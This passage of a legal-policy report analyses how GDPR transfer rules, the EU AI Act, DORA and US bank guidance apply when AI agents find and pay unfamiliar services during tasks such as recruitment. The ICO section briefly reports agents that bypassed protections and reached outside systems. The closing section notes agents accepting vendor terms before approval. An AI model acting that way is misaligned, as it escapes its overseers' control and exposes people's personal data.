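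Clause 14 reflects a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice known as Schrems II. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained about Facebook transferring his data from Ireland to the United States, where intelligence agencies might obtain it. The Court struck down the Privacy Shield, the adequacy decision then in force for certified US companies. It upheld the SCCs, but reasoned that a contract between two companies cannot bind a foreign government. An exporter must therefore check whether the importer can honour the clauses under local law. If it can't, the exporter has to add effective protection, such as encryption, or stop the transfer.

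The parties to the SCCs must document their assessment and show it to a regulator on request. They have to consider the destination country's laws, the type of recipient, the length of the processing chain, any intended onward transfers, the categories of data and the place of storage. A lawyer can write the part on Singapore's laws before any agent starts work, but the rest depends on the company receiving the data. For example, a telecoms provider may be subject to surveillance powers that do not apply to a small skills platform.

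The TikTok case shows that signing SCCs is not enough. TikTok relied on them, but the DPC still found that the company had failed to verify, guarantee and demonstrate essentially equivalent protection for the data. A faster way to sign the clauses would not have fixed this.

### Joining an existing set of clauses

Clause 7, the optional docking clause, lets a company join SCCs that others have already signed, if the existing parties agree. The company completes the Appendix and signs its Annex I.A. It then takes on the rights and obligations of an exporter or importer, but none for the period before it joined.

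To use the docking clause at an agent's speed, an operator would need:

1. An existing set of SCCs that contains Clause 7 and the module that fits the new service.
2. Advance agreement from every existing party to admit any company that meets stated conditions.
3. A service whose software can complete the annexes and sign them with the company's authority.
4. An assessment under Clause 14 that covers both the country and this type of company and transfer.
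5. Software that refuses to send data until all of this is in place and the data match the description in the annexes.

Clause 7 does not prescribe how the existing parties must express their agreement, so it seems they could agree in advance to admit companies that meet set conditions. In principle, they could also sign electronically. The signed text would still have to make clear who sends which data to whom, because a list of companies with no defined transfers between them would not satisfy the annexes.

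The fourth requirement is the hardest to automate. A service could supply structured answers about its ownership, storage and exposure to government requests, and software could compare them with limits that lawyers had set. This might work for low-risk data in a familiar country. For sensitive data, or for a country whose surveillance laws are disputed, the operator would need to examine the company behind the service before relying on its answers.

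The clause is more useful if services join before an agent needs them, perhaps through a shared registry. The agent then only has to confirm that the service has joined and that the planned transfer fits the terms. But by then the operator and the service already have a contract, even if none of the operator's employees has heard of the service.

Approved codes of conduct and certification schemes under Article 46 could work in a similar way. The importer must make binding and enforceable commitments to apply the safeguards, and it could do much of the preparation before a given exporter finds it. The exporter would still have to check that the scheme covers the transfer and that local law doesn't undermine the commitments.

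### The exceptions in Article 49

Article 49 permits some transfers without an adequacy decision or appropriate safeguards. The EDPB interprets these exceptions narrowly, so agents cannot rely on them for transfers in general, although one exception fits certain tasks well.

That exception covers transfers necessary to perform a contract with the person whose data are transferred, or to take steps at that person's request before a contract. The EDPB's Guidelines 2/2018 give the example of a travel agency that sends a client's details to a hotel abroad. If a client asks an AI agent to book a room in Singapore, a hotel there needs the guest's name. The hotel will normally be a controller, so Article 28 does not require a processor contract either. The agent could lawfully find that hotel during the task, subject to the GDPR's other rules.

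Such transfers must also be occasional. The EDPB treats regular transfers within a stable relationship as systematic, which suggests that the exception fits a one-off transfer to a new hotel better than repeated transfers to a regular supplier. But a business can't make routine processing occasional by having its agent choose a different supplier each time.

Using the skills platform is harder to justify. The candidate asked the employer to consider an application, and the employer can do that without sending the CV to Singapore. Convenience or a lower price does not make the transfer necessary.

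Explicit consent is another exception. The employer must first tell the candidate about the risks of sending data to a country without the usual protection, and the consent must be specific to the transfer. When the candidate applies, the employer does not yet know that its agent will find a platform in Singapore. The agent could pause and ask for consent later, but a job applicant may feel unable to refuse, so the consent might not be valid.

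As a last resort, an exporter may transfer personal data on the basis of compelling legitimate interests, but only if the transfer is not repetitive and concerns a limited number of people. The exporter must assess the circumstances, provide suitable safeguards and inform the people affected. It must also notify the regulator, which no operator will want to do for a five-second call to a skills platform.

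### Duties that need a name and duties that need a category

Some GDPR duties allow an operator to describe recipients by category, for example as "providers of skills assessments", which it can do before it knows which companies its agent will use. Other duties require the operator to name the recipient before the call, and some require the name only afterwards.

| Duty | What the operator must identify | When |
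|---|---|---|
| Processor contract (Article 28) and SCCs | The company | Before the data leave |
| Information for the people concerned (Articles 13 and 14) | Recipients or categories of recipients, and any planned transfers abroad | When it collects the data, or within a set period if they come from elsewhere |
| Answer to an access request (Article 15) | The actual recipients, with limited exceptions | After the request |
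| Controller's record of processing (Article 30) | Categories of recipients, but any third country by name | Before a regulator asks for the record, and kept up to date |

In January 2023, in case C-154/21, the Court of Justice held that a person who makes an access request is entitled to know the actual identities of the recipients of their personal data. A man had made such a request to Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, which answered with categories such as advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties. A controller may give only categories if it cannot identify the recipients, in particular because they are not yet known, or if it shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

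An operator may be able to name only a category of recipients before the task, but afterwards it will usually have to name the recipients themselves. Once the agent has sent a candidate's CV to a company, the candidate can ask which company received it. A log that contains only a web domain or a payment address may not be enough to identify the company. The operator could argue that it is unable to identify the recipient, but a court might have little sympathy if the operator sent the data without finding out.

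The trace in *From Rights to Runtime* would help here, because it links each step of the agent's work to data fields, recipients, regions and transfers. The GDPR also requires a controller to tell recipients when it corrects or erases data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The IAPP article therefore recommends that processor contracts provide for detailed logs and a technical way to request deletion. An operator that finds a service once and never contacts it again will struggle to pass on a deletion request.

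AEPD asks for more advance information than the wording of Article 13 requires. If agents bring additional recipients into the processing, it wants the controller to tell people who those recipients are. A cautious operator in Spain would therefore need to name recipients in its privacy notice as well as in its contracts, which leaves little room for agents to search freely for new counterparties. For the Article 30 record, AEPD refers to updating the categories of recipients, which matches the text of the law.

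A privacy notice also has to cover transfers abroad. Of the TikTok fine, €45 million was for an earlier privacy policy that did not name the countries, including China, to which the company transferred data. An operator that doesn't know where its agent will send personal data cannot name those countries in its notice.

### Regulators' positions on agents

Of these regulators, AEPD has published the most detailed position on transfers by agents. If an agent causes additional transfers, the operator must provide the safeguards in Chapter V, inform people properly and record the destination country. If the safeguards are missing, AEPD says the operator will have to consider redesigning the agent or choosing another type. It does not suggest that an agent's speed or autonomy could excuse their absence. An operator can follow this advice and still use agents, for example by limiting the search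 to services that have already signed the SCCs.

The UK regulator, the ICO, has moved from early ideas towards formal rules during 2026. On its *Next steps* page, the ICO warned readers not to treat its January report on agents as guidance. On 8 October, Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents* that the ICO had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems.

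On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. The 37-page document is not binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO takes such a code into account when it enforces the law. The document contains 30 requests for evidence (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). In one, the ICO asks what developers should tell the organisations that use their agents so that those organisations can work out who is a controller and who is a processor. The regulator is still collecting practical answers to this problem, which Jones raises.

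The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026), a report on online advertising, concludes that agents create no new set of data protection requirements for advertising. The ICO also wants organisations to have evidence about their suppliers' data sources, purposes, responsibilities and controls, and not to rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. If it applies the same standard to agents outside advertising, UK operators will need more than an automatically accepted contract.

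Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) matters because many large technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, concerns the use of personal data to train AI models. Several companies had planned to train on private messages extracted by agents or similar tools. The DPC considers such training incompatible with the GDPR and obtained the companies' commitments not to do it. It also objects to training on health and other specially protected data unless the company fully complies with the law.

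The Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) statement does not deal with processor contracts or transfers, but it affects what an operator needs to know about an unfamiliar service. An agent that forwards an email thread to a summarising tool may give the tool's owner the material that the DPC wants to keep out of training. The people who wrote the emails are unlikely to know that an agent was involved. The DPC says it will continue to work with its European counterparts to examine other data protection issues with agents.

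The EDPB's texts on processors and transfers were written for organisations in general, but they also apply to agents. Its Recommendations 01/2020, which followed Schrems II, set out six steps for exporters. The first is "know your transfers", including onward transfers. An operator cannot know these beforehand if its agent is free to find new recipients.

### The four calls from Paris

Suppose an employer in Paris is the controller and has cleared none of the four services in Jones's example, and the agent sends each of them personal data about a candidate. The lack of a processor contract could stop all four calls. The transfer rules stop the call to Singapore and perhaps the one to the United States, but not the other two. Jones's argument that companies are expected under EU law to settle supplier relationships in advance therefore applies more strongly to the processor contracts required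 by Article 28 than to transfers.

The Swiss salary tool raises no transfer problem, because the Commission recognised Switzerland's data protection law as adequate in 2000 and confirmed the decision in January 2024. If the agent sends a CV for the tool to analyse, the Swiss company is a processor and the employer needs a contract with it. If the agent sends only a job title, a city and a level of experience, the company will normally have no role under data protection law, and the call can go ahead. The employer can limit the agent to those details before it knows which salary tool the agent will find.

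An adequacy decision also covers the UK verification service. The Commission renewed the decision in December 2025, and it runs until 27 December 2031 unless the Commission or the Court of Justice ends it earlier. If the service contacts universities on the employer's behalf to confirm a degree, it is probably a processor, and the employer needs a contract with it under Article 28. If it answers from a database that it runs for its own purposes, it is probably a separate controller. The employer then doesn't need an Article 28 contract, but it does need a legal basis for the disclosure and must have informed the candidate. Of the four calls, the call to this service is the most likely to be lawful with personal data and no prior agreement.

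Sending candidates' data to the psychometric test provider in the United States depends on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The Commission's adequacy decision of July 2023 covers only US companies that have certified their compliance and appear on a public list. Software can check the list during the call. It should also check whether the company's certification covers human-resources data, and the employer's lawyers should decide beforehand whether candidates' data count as such. A listed company that only scores tests for the employer still needs a processor contract, because the framework requires one.

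The framework has a less secure history than the other two decisions. The Court of Justice struck down both of its predecessors, Safe Harbor in 2015 and the Privacy Shield in 2020. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the current framework, and the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. The court judged the decision on the facts of 2023, so it did not settle the effect of later changes in the United States. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. An operator that relies on the framework should have its software check both that the company is on the list and that the decision is still in force.

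If the US company is not on the list, the employer needs SCCs, which the company must sign, or another safeguard. The Clause 14 assessment is easier for the US than for most countries because the EDPB lets exporters take into account the Commission's assessment of US surveillance law.

Singapore has no adequacy decision, and in this example no SCCs cover the skills platform there. The exceptions in Article 49 do not apply, so the agent must not send the candidate's CV. If the platform had joined the employer's SCCs through the docking clause a week earlier, with a completed assessment, the same call could be lawful and take no longer.

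The employer might still get some use from the platform without sending personal data. AEPD illustrates data minimisation with a guest list. Someone who needs to know whether one employee is on it can ask the organiser instead of downloading the whole list. Similarly, the agent could ask the Singapore platform which skills a payroll manager usually needs and compare the answer with the CV in Paris. Sending the CV without the candidate's name would be less safe, because an unusual career can identify a person. The Court of Justice held in EDPS v SRB, in September 2025, that whether such data remain personal for a recipient depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The agent would have very little information about a new platform's ability to do so.

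## The EU AI Act: assessment before sale and agreements with suppliers

The employer in Paris might lawfully send a candidate's data to the UK verification service without a prior agreement. But the agent's call to that service could still cause a problem under the EU AI Act, which regulates the agent itself. The Act requires a recruitment agent to be assessed before it is sold or put into use, and that assessment cannot cover a service that does not exist yet.

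### How a recruitment agent reaches the market

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk AI systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside check under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their purpose. The list includes recruitment because, according to the Act's preamble, recruitment systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and perpetuate discrimination. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent that screens CVs or ranks candidates is high-risk however its provider describes the technology.

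The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. An employer that buys a recruitment agent is a deployer, which has fewer duties. An employer that builds one for itself is the provider. Before a recruitment agent goes on sale or into use, the provider must:

1. State its intended purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.
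2. Meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. Document the system, including how it interacts with outside software and other AI systems.
4. Carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the requirements. Providers of recruitment systems do this themselves, without an outside body.
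5. Sign a declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark and register the system in a public EU database.

The maker approves its own product in advance. No public authority has to clear the agent, and the Act contains no list of permitted suppliers. Counterparties matter because their services can change how well the agent works and how it affects candidates.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the earlier date applies to the purposes in Annex III, including recruitment, and the later one to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by a cut-off date are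 largely exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after that date. Adding open discovery to an older recruitment agent could count as such a change.

### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) applies to third parties that supply AI systems, tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system. The provider and the supplier must have a written agreement that specifies the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. For a psychometric test, the agreement might cover error rates for different groups of candidates, a test account and advance notice of new versions.

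Suppose the agent finds a test service that went online last week, months after the provider finished its assessment, and the provider has no agreement with the company that runs the service. Jones's objection that EU law expects companies to settle supplier relationships in advance applies here. Jones adds that responsibility is then spread across so many parties that none of them has a complete picture. Ryan Donnelly, who works for Enzai, a company that sells AI compliance software, defends the Act in *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break*. But Donnelly accepts this point about agreements, writing that relationships settled in advance "simply cannot exist" when agents choose tools as they work.

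As with a processor contract, signing could be quick, because software could accept a standard agreement during the call. The Act allows the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to recommend voluntary model terms for these contracts. But the agreement is meant to give the provider information for its compliance work, much of which comes before the sale. Information that arrives during the call is too late for the original assessment, and somebody still has to judge whether the test is accurate and fair.

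The wording of Article 25(4) includes services that a high-risk system merely uses. A provider might still argue that it does not cover a service the agent found on its own, because the Act's preamble describes supplies that the provider incorporates into its system. Even if the provider won this argument, it would have to show, without information from the supplier, that its agent evaluates candidates accurately.

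The duty to make an agreement also falls on the supplier. The skills platform in Singapore may not know that the request it answered came from a high-risk system. It could try to protect itself by banning use for recruitment in its terms. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that a company that forbids others to turn its AI system into a high-risk one is free of certain duties to help them. But Article 25(4) has no such exemption, so the ban might not free the platform from its duties as a supplier.

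Article 25(4) exempts third parties that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. If the agent downloads an open-source program that converts salaries between currencies, the provider needs no agreement with the program's developers. The operator can also run the program on its own machine, so there may be no counterparty that receives data.

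The open-source exception helps less with a service that somebody else runs. According to the preamble, suppliers that charge for AI components or otherwise make money from them should not benefit from the Act's open-source exceptions. A service that charges for each call through x402 would therefore probably need an agreement even if its code were public. The exception removes only the need for an agreement, so a provider remains responsible for a recruitment agent that ranks candidates badly because of a free tool.

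### When a new service is a substantial modification

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system goes on sale or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

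Donnelly sees a dilemma when an agent calls a service that is new to it. If every such call counts as a substantial modification, the provider must keep repeating the assessment, which would be absurd, but if none does, important changes in risk go unexamined. The definition can avoid both problems because an unforeseen change counts only if it affects compliance or the system's purpose. A new source of Swiss salary figures that a recruiter uses as background will usually affect neither, but a new psychometric test that moves candidates up or down a ranking could easily affect accuracy and bias.

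Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then starts using the system for internal promotions too, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. Schnurr considers these changes likely to amount to a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them. An agent that finds a video-analysis service during a task gains a similar feature without the HR department deciding to add it. If the service also infers candidates' emotions, using it could breach the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace.

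When a new service gives the agent a new function, the provider would have a weak argument that nothing has changed, even if the agent's code, model and ability to search are the same as on the day of the assessment. Schnurr lists the addition of external tools among the changes that may alter a system's risks and so affect compliance.

Someone therefore has to work out how the new service affects the agent's results before anyone relies on them. Agent Cards and registry entries describe what a service offers, but they contain no evidence of how it would affect a ranking of payroll managers. An agent might also add twenty services over a year, none of which matters much alone, and end up working very differently without anyone noticing. For such gradual changes, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether minor updates together amount to a substantial modification.

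The operator can also become responsible for the assessment. Suppose the employer in Paris buys an agent that can use ten services and connects it to a public registry. If that is a substantial modification, the employer becomes the provider of the modified system and has to assess it. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require the employer to tell the original provider about the change.

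### Monitoring after the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems (Article 72(2)). The provider is not in breach merely because a service appeared after the assessment, since it can include that service in its analysis after learning of it.

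Donnelly mentions problems of scope, access and timing with this duty. The phrase "other AI systems" excludes a salary database that runs on ordinary software, although wrong figures from it could do just as much harm. The provider would have to catch the error through its general performance monitoring. The provider may also lack the necessary records, since the agent runs at the employer and a protocol such as A2A hides how the other agent reached its answer. By the time the provider has analysed a bad interaction, the employer may already have rejected the candidate.

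Even known systems can affect each other in ways that are hard to see. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the scoring system's provider updates it to be more accurate for elderly patients, the alarms may become less reliable even though the alarm system itself hasn't changed. The hospital's providers know which systems they have connected and can compare results before and after the update, but if a recruitment agent used a skills platform only once, the agent's provider would have no such results to compare.

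### Whether the defence covers open discovery

According to Donnelly, the Act's definition of an AI system clearly covers agents, because it refers to varying levels of autonomy and to outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. The Act's practical duties fit agents poorly, but Donnelly expects technical standards, Commission guidance and changes to the list of high-risk purposes to solve much of that problem.

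Nannini and colleagues give the more specific defence, that an agent's selection of tools from a documented catalogue is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour. They think continued learning after the sale may amount to one. They consider the hardest case to be an agent that discovers new ways to use tools or extends its work beyond the documented uses. The law firm Bristows also considers a foreseen choice from a documented catalogue unlikely to be a substantial modification, but its agreement adds little independent support because it takes the distinction from Nannini and colleagues' paper.

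This defence is convincing for catalogues. It becomes weaker as the agent gains freedom:

| Provision | Service from an assessed catalogue | New service of a type that the provider described and limited | Any service the agent can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written agreement, Article 25(4) | The provider can sign it before the sale | Possible if the service has already accepted standard terms | Usually missing |
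| Substantial modification, Article 3(23) | Unlikely while the service works as it did in testing | Depends on how much the service can affect the result | Likely if the service affects how the agent evaluates candidates |
| Monitoring, Article 72(2) | The provider can compare results with its tests | The provider can compare results with the limits it set | The provider may have a log but nothing to compare it with |

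Providers have some flexibility under the middle column. A provider could state in its assessment that the agent may use new sources of published salary statistics, but sends them only a job title and a city, and shows the figures to a recruiter without using them to rank anyone. The provider could then test the agent with accurate, outdated and absurd figures. Using a salary service that appears a year later would arguably be a foreseen change, because the provider has limited the harm any such service can do.

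The Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. Schnurr adds that these changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Providers therefore have an incentive to describe a wide range of future changes, but they must be able to show that the agent complies across that range.

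No provider can do this for every psychometric test that might be put online. Each test has its own questions, scoring and errors, and the result may decide whether a person gets an interview. Describing the category in advance doesn't show that a particular test is fair. The EU database might help a little once the high-risk rules apply. An AI system intended to evaluate job candidates is itself high-risk, so its provider will normally have to register it, and the agent's software could refuse any such system that isn't in the database. But registration records the provider's own assessment of the test, which doesn't cover how the test works with this agent.

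Nannini and colleagues want providers to save regular, dated records of an agent's tools, memory and rules, to compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and to have a procedure for deciding when a change is substantial. Bristows suggests using the assessed system as a fixed baseline for the same purpose. These measures let a provider show when the agent went outside its catalogue, but they do not amount to approval of the service it found there.

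Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider cannot lawfully market a high-risk agent if it cannot trace how the agent's behaviour changes. They described this as current law in April 2026, before the postponement. For recruitment agents, their reading now applies from December 2027. Donnelly also concedes that standards and guidance cannot fix everything, and thinks new legislation will probably be needed to cover suppliers that do not know they are part of an agent's work and to replace a single assessment with a continuous one. His defence of the Act therefore does not extend to open discovery, which would need both changes.

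### What the Commission and the standards bodies have said

The Commission's Service Desk states that the existing definitions cover agents, which must therefore follow the Act's ordinary rules. It does not explain how Article 25(4) applies to a tool that an agent finds during a task. The AI Office has invited bids for technical work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, are not binding but affect companies that sell general-purpose agents. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes the system for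 recruitment. A company that sells an agent as able to find any tool for any task could therefore be selling a high-risk system.

The draft mentions separate guidelines on Article 25 that the Commission was still preparing. In June 2026, Schnurr also described the AI Office's guidance on substantial modification as forthcoming. Schnurr recommends borrowing from the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. One question in that guidance is whether a software update creates risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. The same question would work for a newly found service, but answering it requires knowledge of the service.

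Technical standards could give providers more certainty. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has officially published, authorities presume that it meets the matching requirements. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies writing the standards, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, and were still developing the others.

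Nannini and colleagues expect the risk management standard to make providers consider how autonomous a system is, and the cybersecurity standard to address the privileges of systems that call tools. Confidentiality rules prevented them from quoting most of the drafts. In November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

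In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) want the standards to address agents explicitly. Their priorities are human oversight, the handling of personal data across changing contexts, and accuracy in open-ended tasks. Agreements with suppliers are not among these priorities, so standards that addressed all three could still leave it unclear how Article 25(4) applies to agents that find new counterparties during a task.

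The Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society groups, met on 16 November 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Forum's members discussed AI agents as a possible subject for future advice.

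## Vendor approval in companies and banks

Most large companies vet their suppliers even when no statute requires it. Their purchasing rules also cover services that fall outside data protection law and the AI Act, such as a Swiss salary tool that gives a recruiter background figures and receives only a job title and a city. In the financial sector, lawmakers and supervisors have turned much of this practice into formal rules. A bank's agent can therefore break the law by making a call that would only breach internal purchasing rules at another company.

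### From request to review

A typical approval has six steps:

1. An employee requests the service and explains what it is for, which data it will receive and what would happen if it failed. The answers determine how closely the company examines the supplier.
2. The supplier completes a security questionnaire and provides an audit report. A common one is the SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the supplier's security controls.
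3. Lawyers read the terms, mainly for liability, use of data and termination.
4. Someone with authority to commit the company signs the contract.
5. The purchasing department enters the supplier in a vendor register, with its legal name, the data it receives and the employee responsible for it.
6. The company reviews the supplier periodically, often every year if the supplier is important.

How long approval takes depends on the risk and on how quickly the supplier answers, and reliable industry-wide figures are scarce. The fuller version of the SOC 2 audit report, called Type II, covers how the supplier's controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, so a service that went online last week cannot have one.

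The number of vendors is also a problem. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), a report by four US trade groups, puts it at "hundreds or thousands" per bank. Banks already use AI to analyse questionnaires and score risks, which reduces reading time, but they still have to wait for vendors to answer. Small technology vendors often answer poorly because they don't know what banks have to ask them. Providers of the obscure services an agent might find are likely to have the same trouble.

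The trade groups want supervisors to rely less on complete checks before a contract and more on continuous monitoring and "circuit breakers", which are controls that contain a failure. They have an interest in lighter supervision, but they are right that a supplier can change soon after a check. Their alternative still depends on an existing relationship with the supplier, because the controls they describe include contractual rights and backup suppliers. If an agent sends data to an unknown service, a circuit breaker can block further calls but cannot recover the data already sent.

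A buyer now also has to ask about its suppliers' agents. Yvonne Dunn of the law firm Pinsent Masons points out in the firm's *Agentic AI changes supplier due diligence for financial services firms, say experts* that a supplier's agent could query a third party by itself. She advises customers to find out where a human is involved. If humans only supervise the agent, or play no part, she expects customers to demand automatic stops for actions outside strict limits.

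### What DORA requires before a contract

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. If the employer in Paris is a bank, DORA governs its use of digital and data services ("ICT services"), whether or not they involve personal data.

Article 28 requires the bank, before signing a contract, to determine whether the service supports a critical or important function, identify the risks and any conflicts of interest, and carry out due diligence on the provider. It may sign only with providers that meet appropriate information security standards.

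The bank must also keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services and show it to its supervisor on request. A regulation of November 2024, which the law firm Elvinger Hoss (2025) lists among DORA's implementing rules, sets standard templates for the register. The templates call for an official identifier for each provider that is a company. An agent that knows a provider only by its web domain or wallet address cannot supply that identifier.

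Article 30 prescribes the content of the contract, which must be in writing and in a single durable document. Every contract for ICT services must cover, among other things:

- what the service does and at what level of quality;
- the countries where the provider works and keeps the data, with advance notice of any change;
- the protection of the data, and their return if the provider becomes insolvent;
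- help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand;
- cooperation with the bank's supervisors;
- rights to terminate.

If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs contingency plans, an exit period long enough to move elsewhere, and rights to inspect and audit the provider. As with a processor contract, an agent could quickly accept standard terms that cover the basic list. But a company that charges a cent per call has little reason to give a bank unrestricted rights to inspect and audit it.

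Delegated Regulation 2025/532, in force since July 2025, governs the subcontracting of services that support critical or important functions. The bank must assess beforehand whether the provider can choose and monitor its subcontractors properly. The provider must announce material changes to its subcontracting in advance, and may make them only after the bank has approved them or let the notice period pass without objecting. If a provider's agent hands a material part of such a service to a company it has just found, the provider has broken this rule, even if the bank never notices. DORA has no comparable notice procedure for other services.

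### Whether a single call is an ICT service

All of this depends on how DORA defines ICT services. Article 3(21), quoted in Mondaq's *Exploring the meaning of ICT services under DORA*, covers digital and data services that a provider supplies to users "on an ongoing basis". A bank could argue that a single call lasting one second is not ongoing.

The European Commission has given only general guidance on what counts as an ICT service. It says in *DORA030*, a question-and-answer page of the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, that the definition is intentionally broad and that each financial firm must assess its own services. In October 2024, somebody asked the EU's securities supervisor, ESMA, which criteria show that a service is ongoing. ESMA's *ICT Service definition* (2024) lists the question as rejected.

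The phrase could plausibly mean either that the bank must use the service over time or only that the provider must offer it continuously. Under the second reading, almost every online tool qualifies, even for a customer that calls it once. The first reading fits DORA's purpose better, because a bank does not depend on a service that it uses once and never needs again. A one-off call is therefore probably outside the definition, although a supervisor could disagree.

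The bank can rarely be certain that an agent's call to a service will stay isolated. An account, a subscription or a deposit for future requests would suggest an ongoing service from the start. Even without these, an agent might return to the same salary tool every week, and at some point the use would become ongoing without anyone having decided on it. To rely on the exemption, the bank would need software that counts calls by company rather than by domain, since one company can run services under several domains.

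If the call falls within the definition, it is unlawful until the bank has completed due diligence, signed a contract with the required terms and updated the register. If it falls outside, DORA's rules on third-party providers do not apply, but the bank must still manage its technology risks, report major incidents and comply with the GDPR. Oddly, a bank must investigate a supplier it uses every day but, under the exemption, may not have to investigate one that its agent uses once, even though it knows far less about that supplier.

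Some regulated companies also fall outside the definition because the Commission's answer treats a digital service as financial, rather than ICT, if a regulated financial firm provides it in connection with its regulated services. An agent could therefore get a currency quote from a licensed bank without triggering DORA's third-party rules, but this exclusion would not cover a data company without a licence.

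### US guidance in the course of replacement

The US interagency guidance of June 2023 does not require a third-party relationship to be ongoing, so a single call could count as one. The guidance is still in effect, but the federal bank regulators proposed a replacement on 11 September 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), comments are open until 16 December, and the regulators will rescind the existing guidance once they finish the new one.

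Both versions are non-binding. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes the main differences:

| Subject | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of third parties | Complete | "May be useful"; a bank may leave out many relationships with limited risk |
| Closest oversight | Third parties that support "critical activities" | "Higher-risk" relationships |
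| Contracts and monitoring | Detailed lists of factors to consider | No such lists |
| The bank's own assessment of risk | No special deference | Examiners consider the bank's "reasonable judgment" |
| Shared checks | Less prominent | Banks may use a consortium, a standards body or outside auditors |

The proposal would make low-risk discovery easier. A US bank could decide in advance that lookups of published salary data pose little risk, and then not record every company that answers one. In effect, the bank would approve a category of calls instead of each counterparty. It would still be responsible for regulated banking activities that third parties carry out for it.

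The proposed test for higher risk is poorly suited to agents that find new counterparties during a task. In Morrison Foerster's summary, a relationship is higher-risk if its disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law or, with material likelihood, material harm to the bank's finances. This measures the effect of losing the service. When an agent contacts a new counterparty, the greater danger is usually that the counterparty will keep the customer's data, even if the service works as intended.

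How examiners apply the 2023 guidance matters as much as its text. Banks told the trade groups that some examiners treat it as a checklist, although it is not meant to be one. Yet banks also value its detail, because they can cite it when a powerful supplier refuses to answer questions, and shorter guidance would give them less to cite.

US supervisors have said little about agents that choose suppliers. Their revised guidance on model risk, issued in April 2026, expressly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. On 4 November, the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence". The OCC uses that term to mean AI, in line with a recent executive order. The framework includes a component on third-party and vendor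 risk.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. A bank may classify its uses of AI by their possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", rather than by how advanced the technology is. Under that approach, an agent allowed to choose its own counterparties would call for tighter controls than one limited to a fixed list, even if both run on the same model.

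### When an agent accepts the terms

Vendor approval normally ends with a signature. An agent may accept a vendor's terms before the earlier steps are done, either by ticking a box or by using a service whose terms treat use as acceptance.

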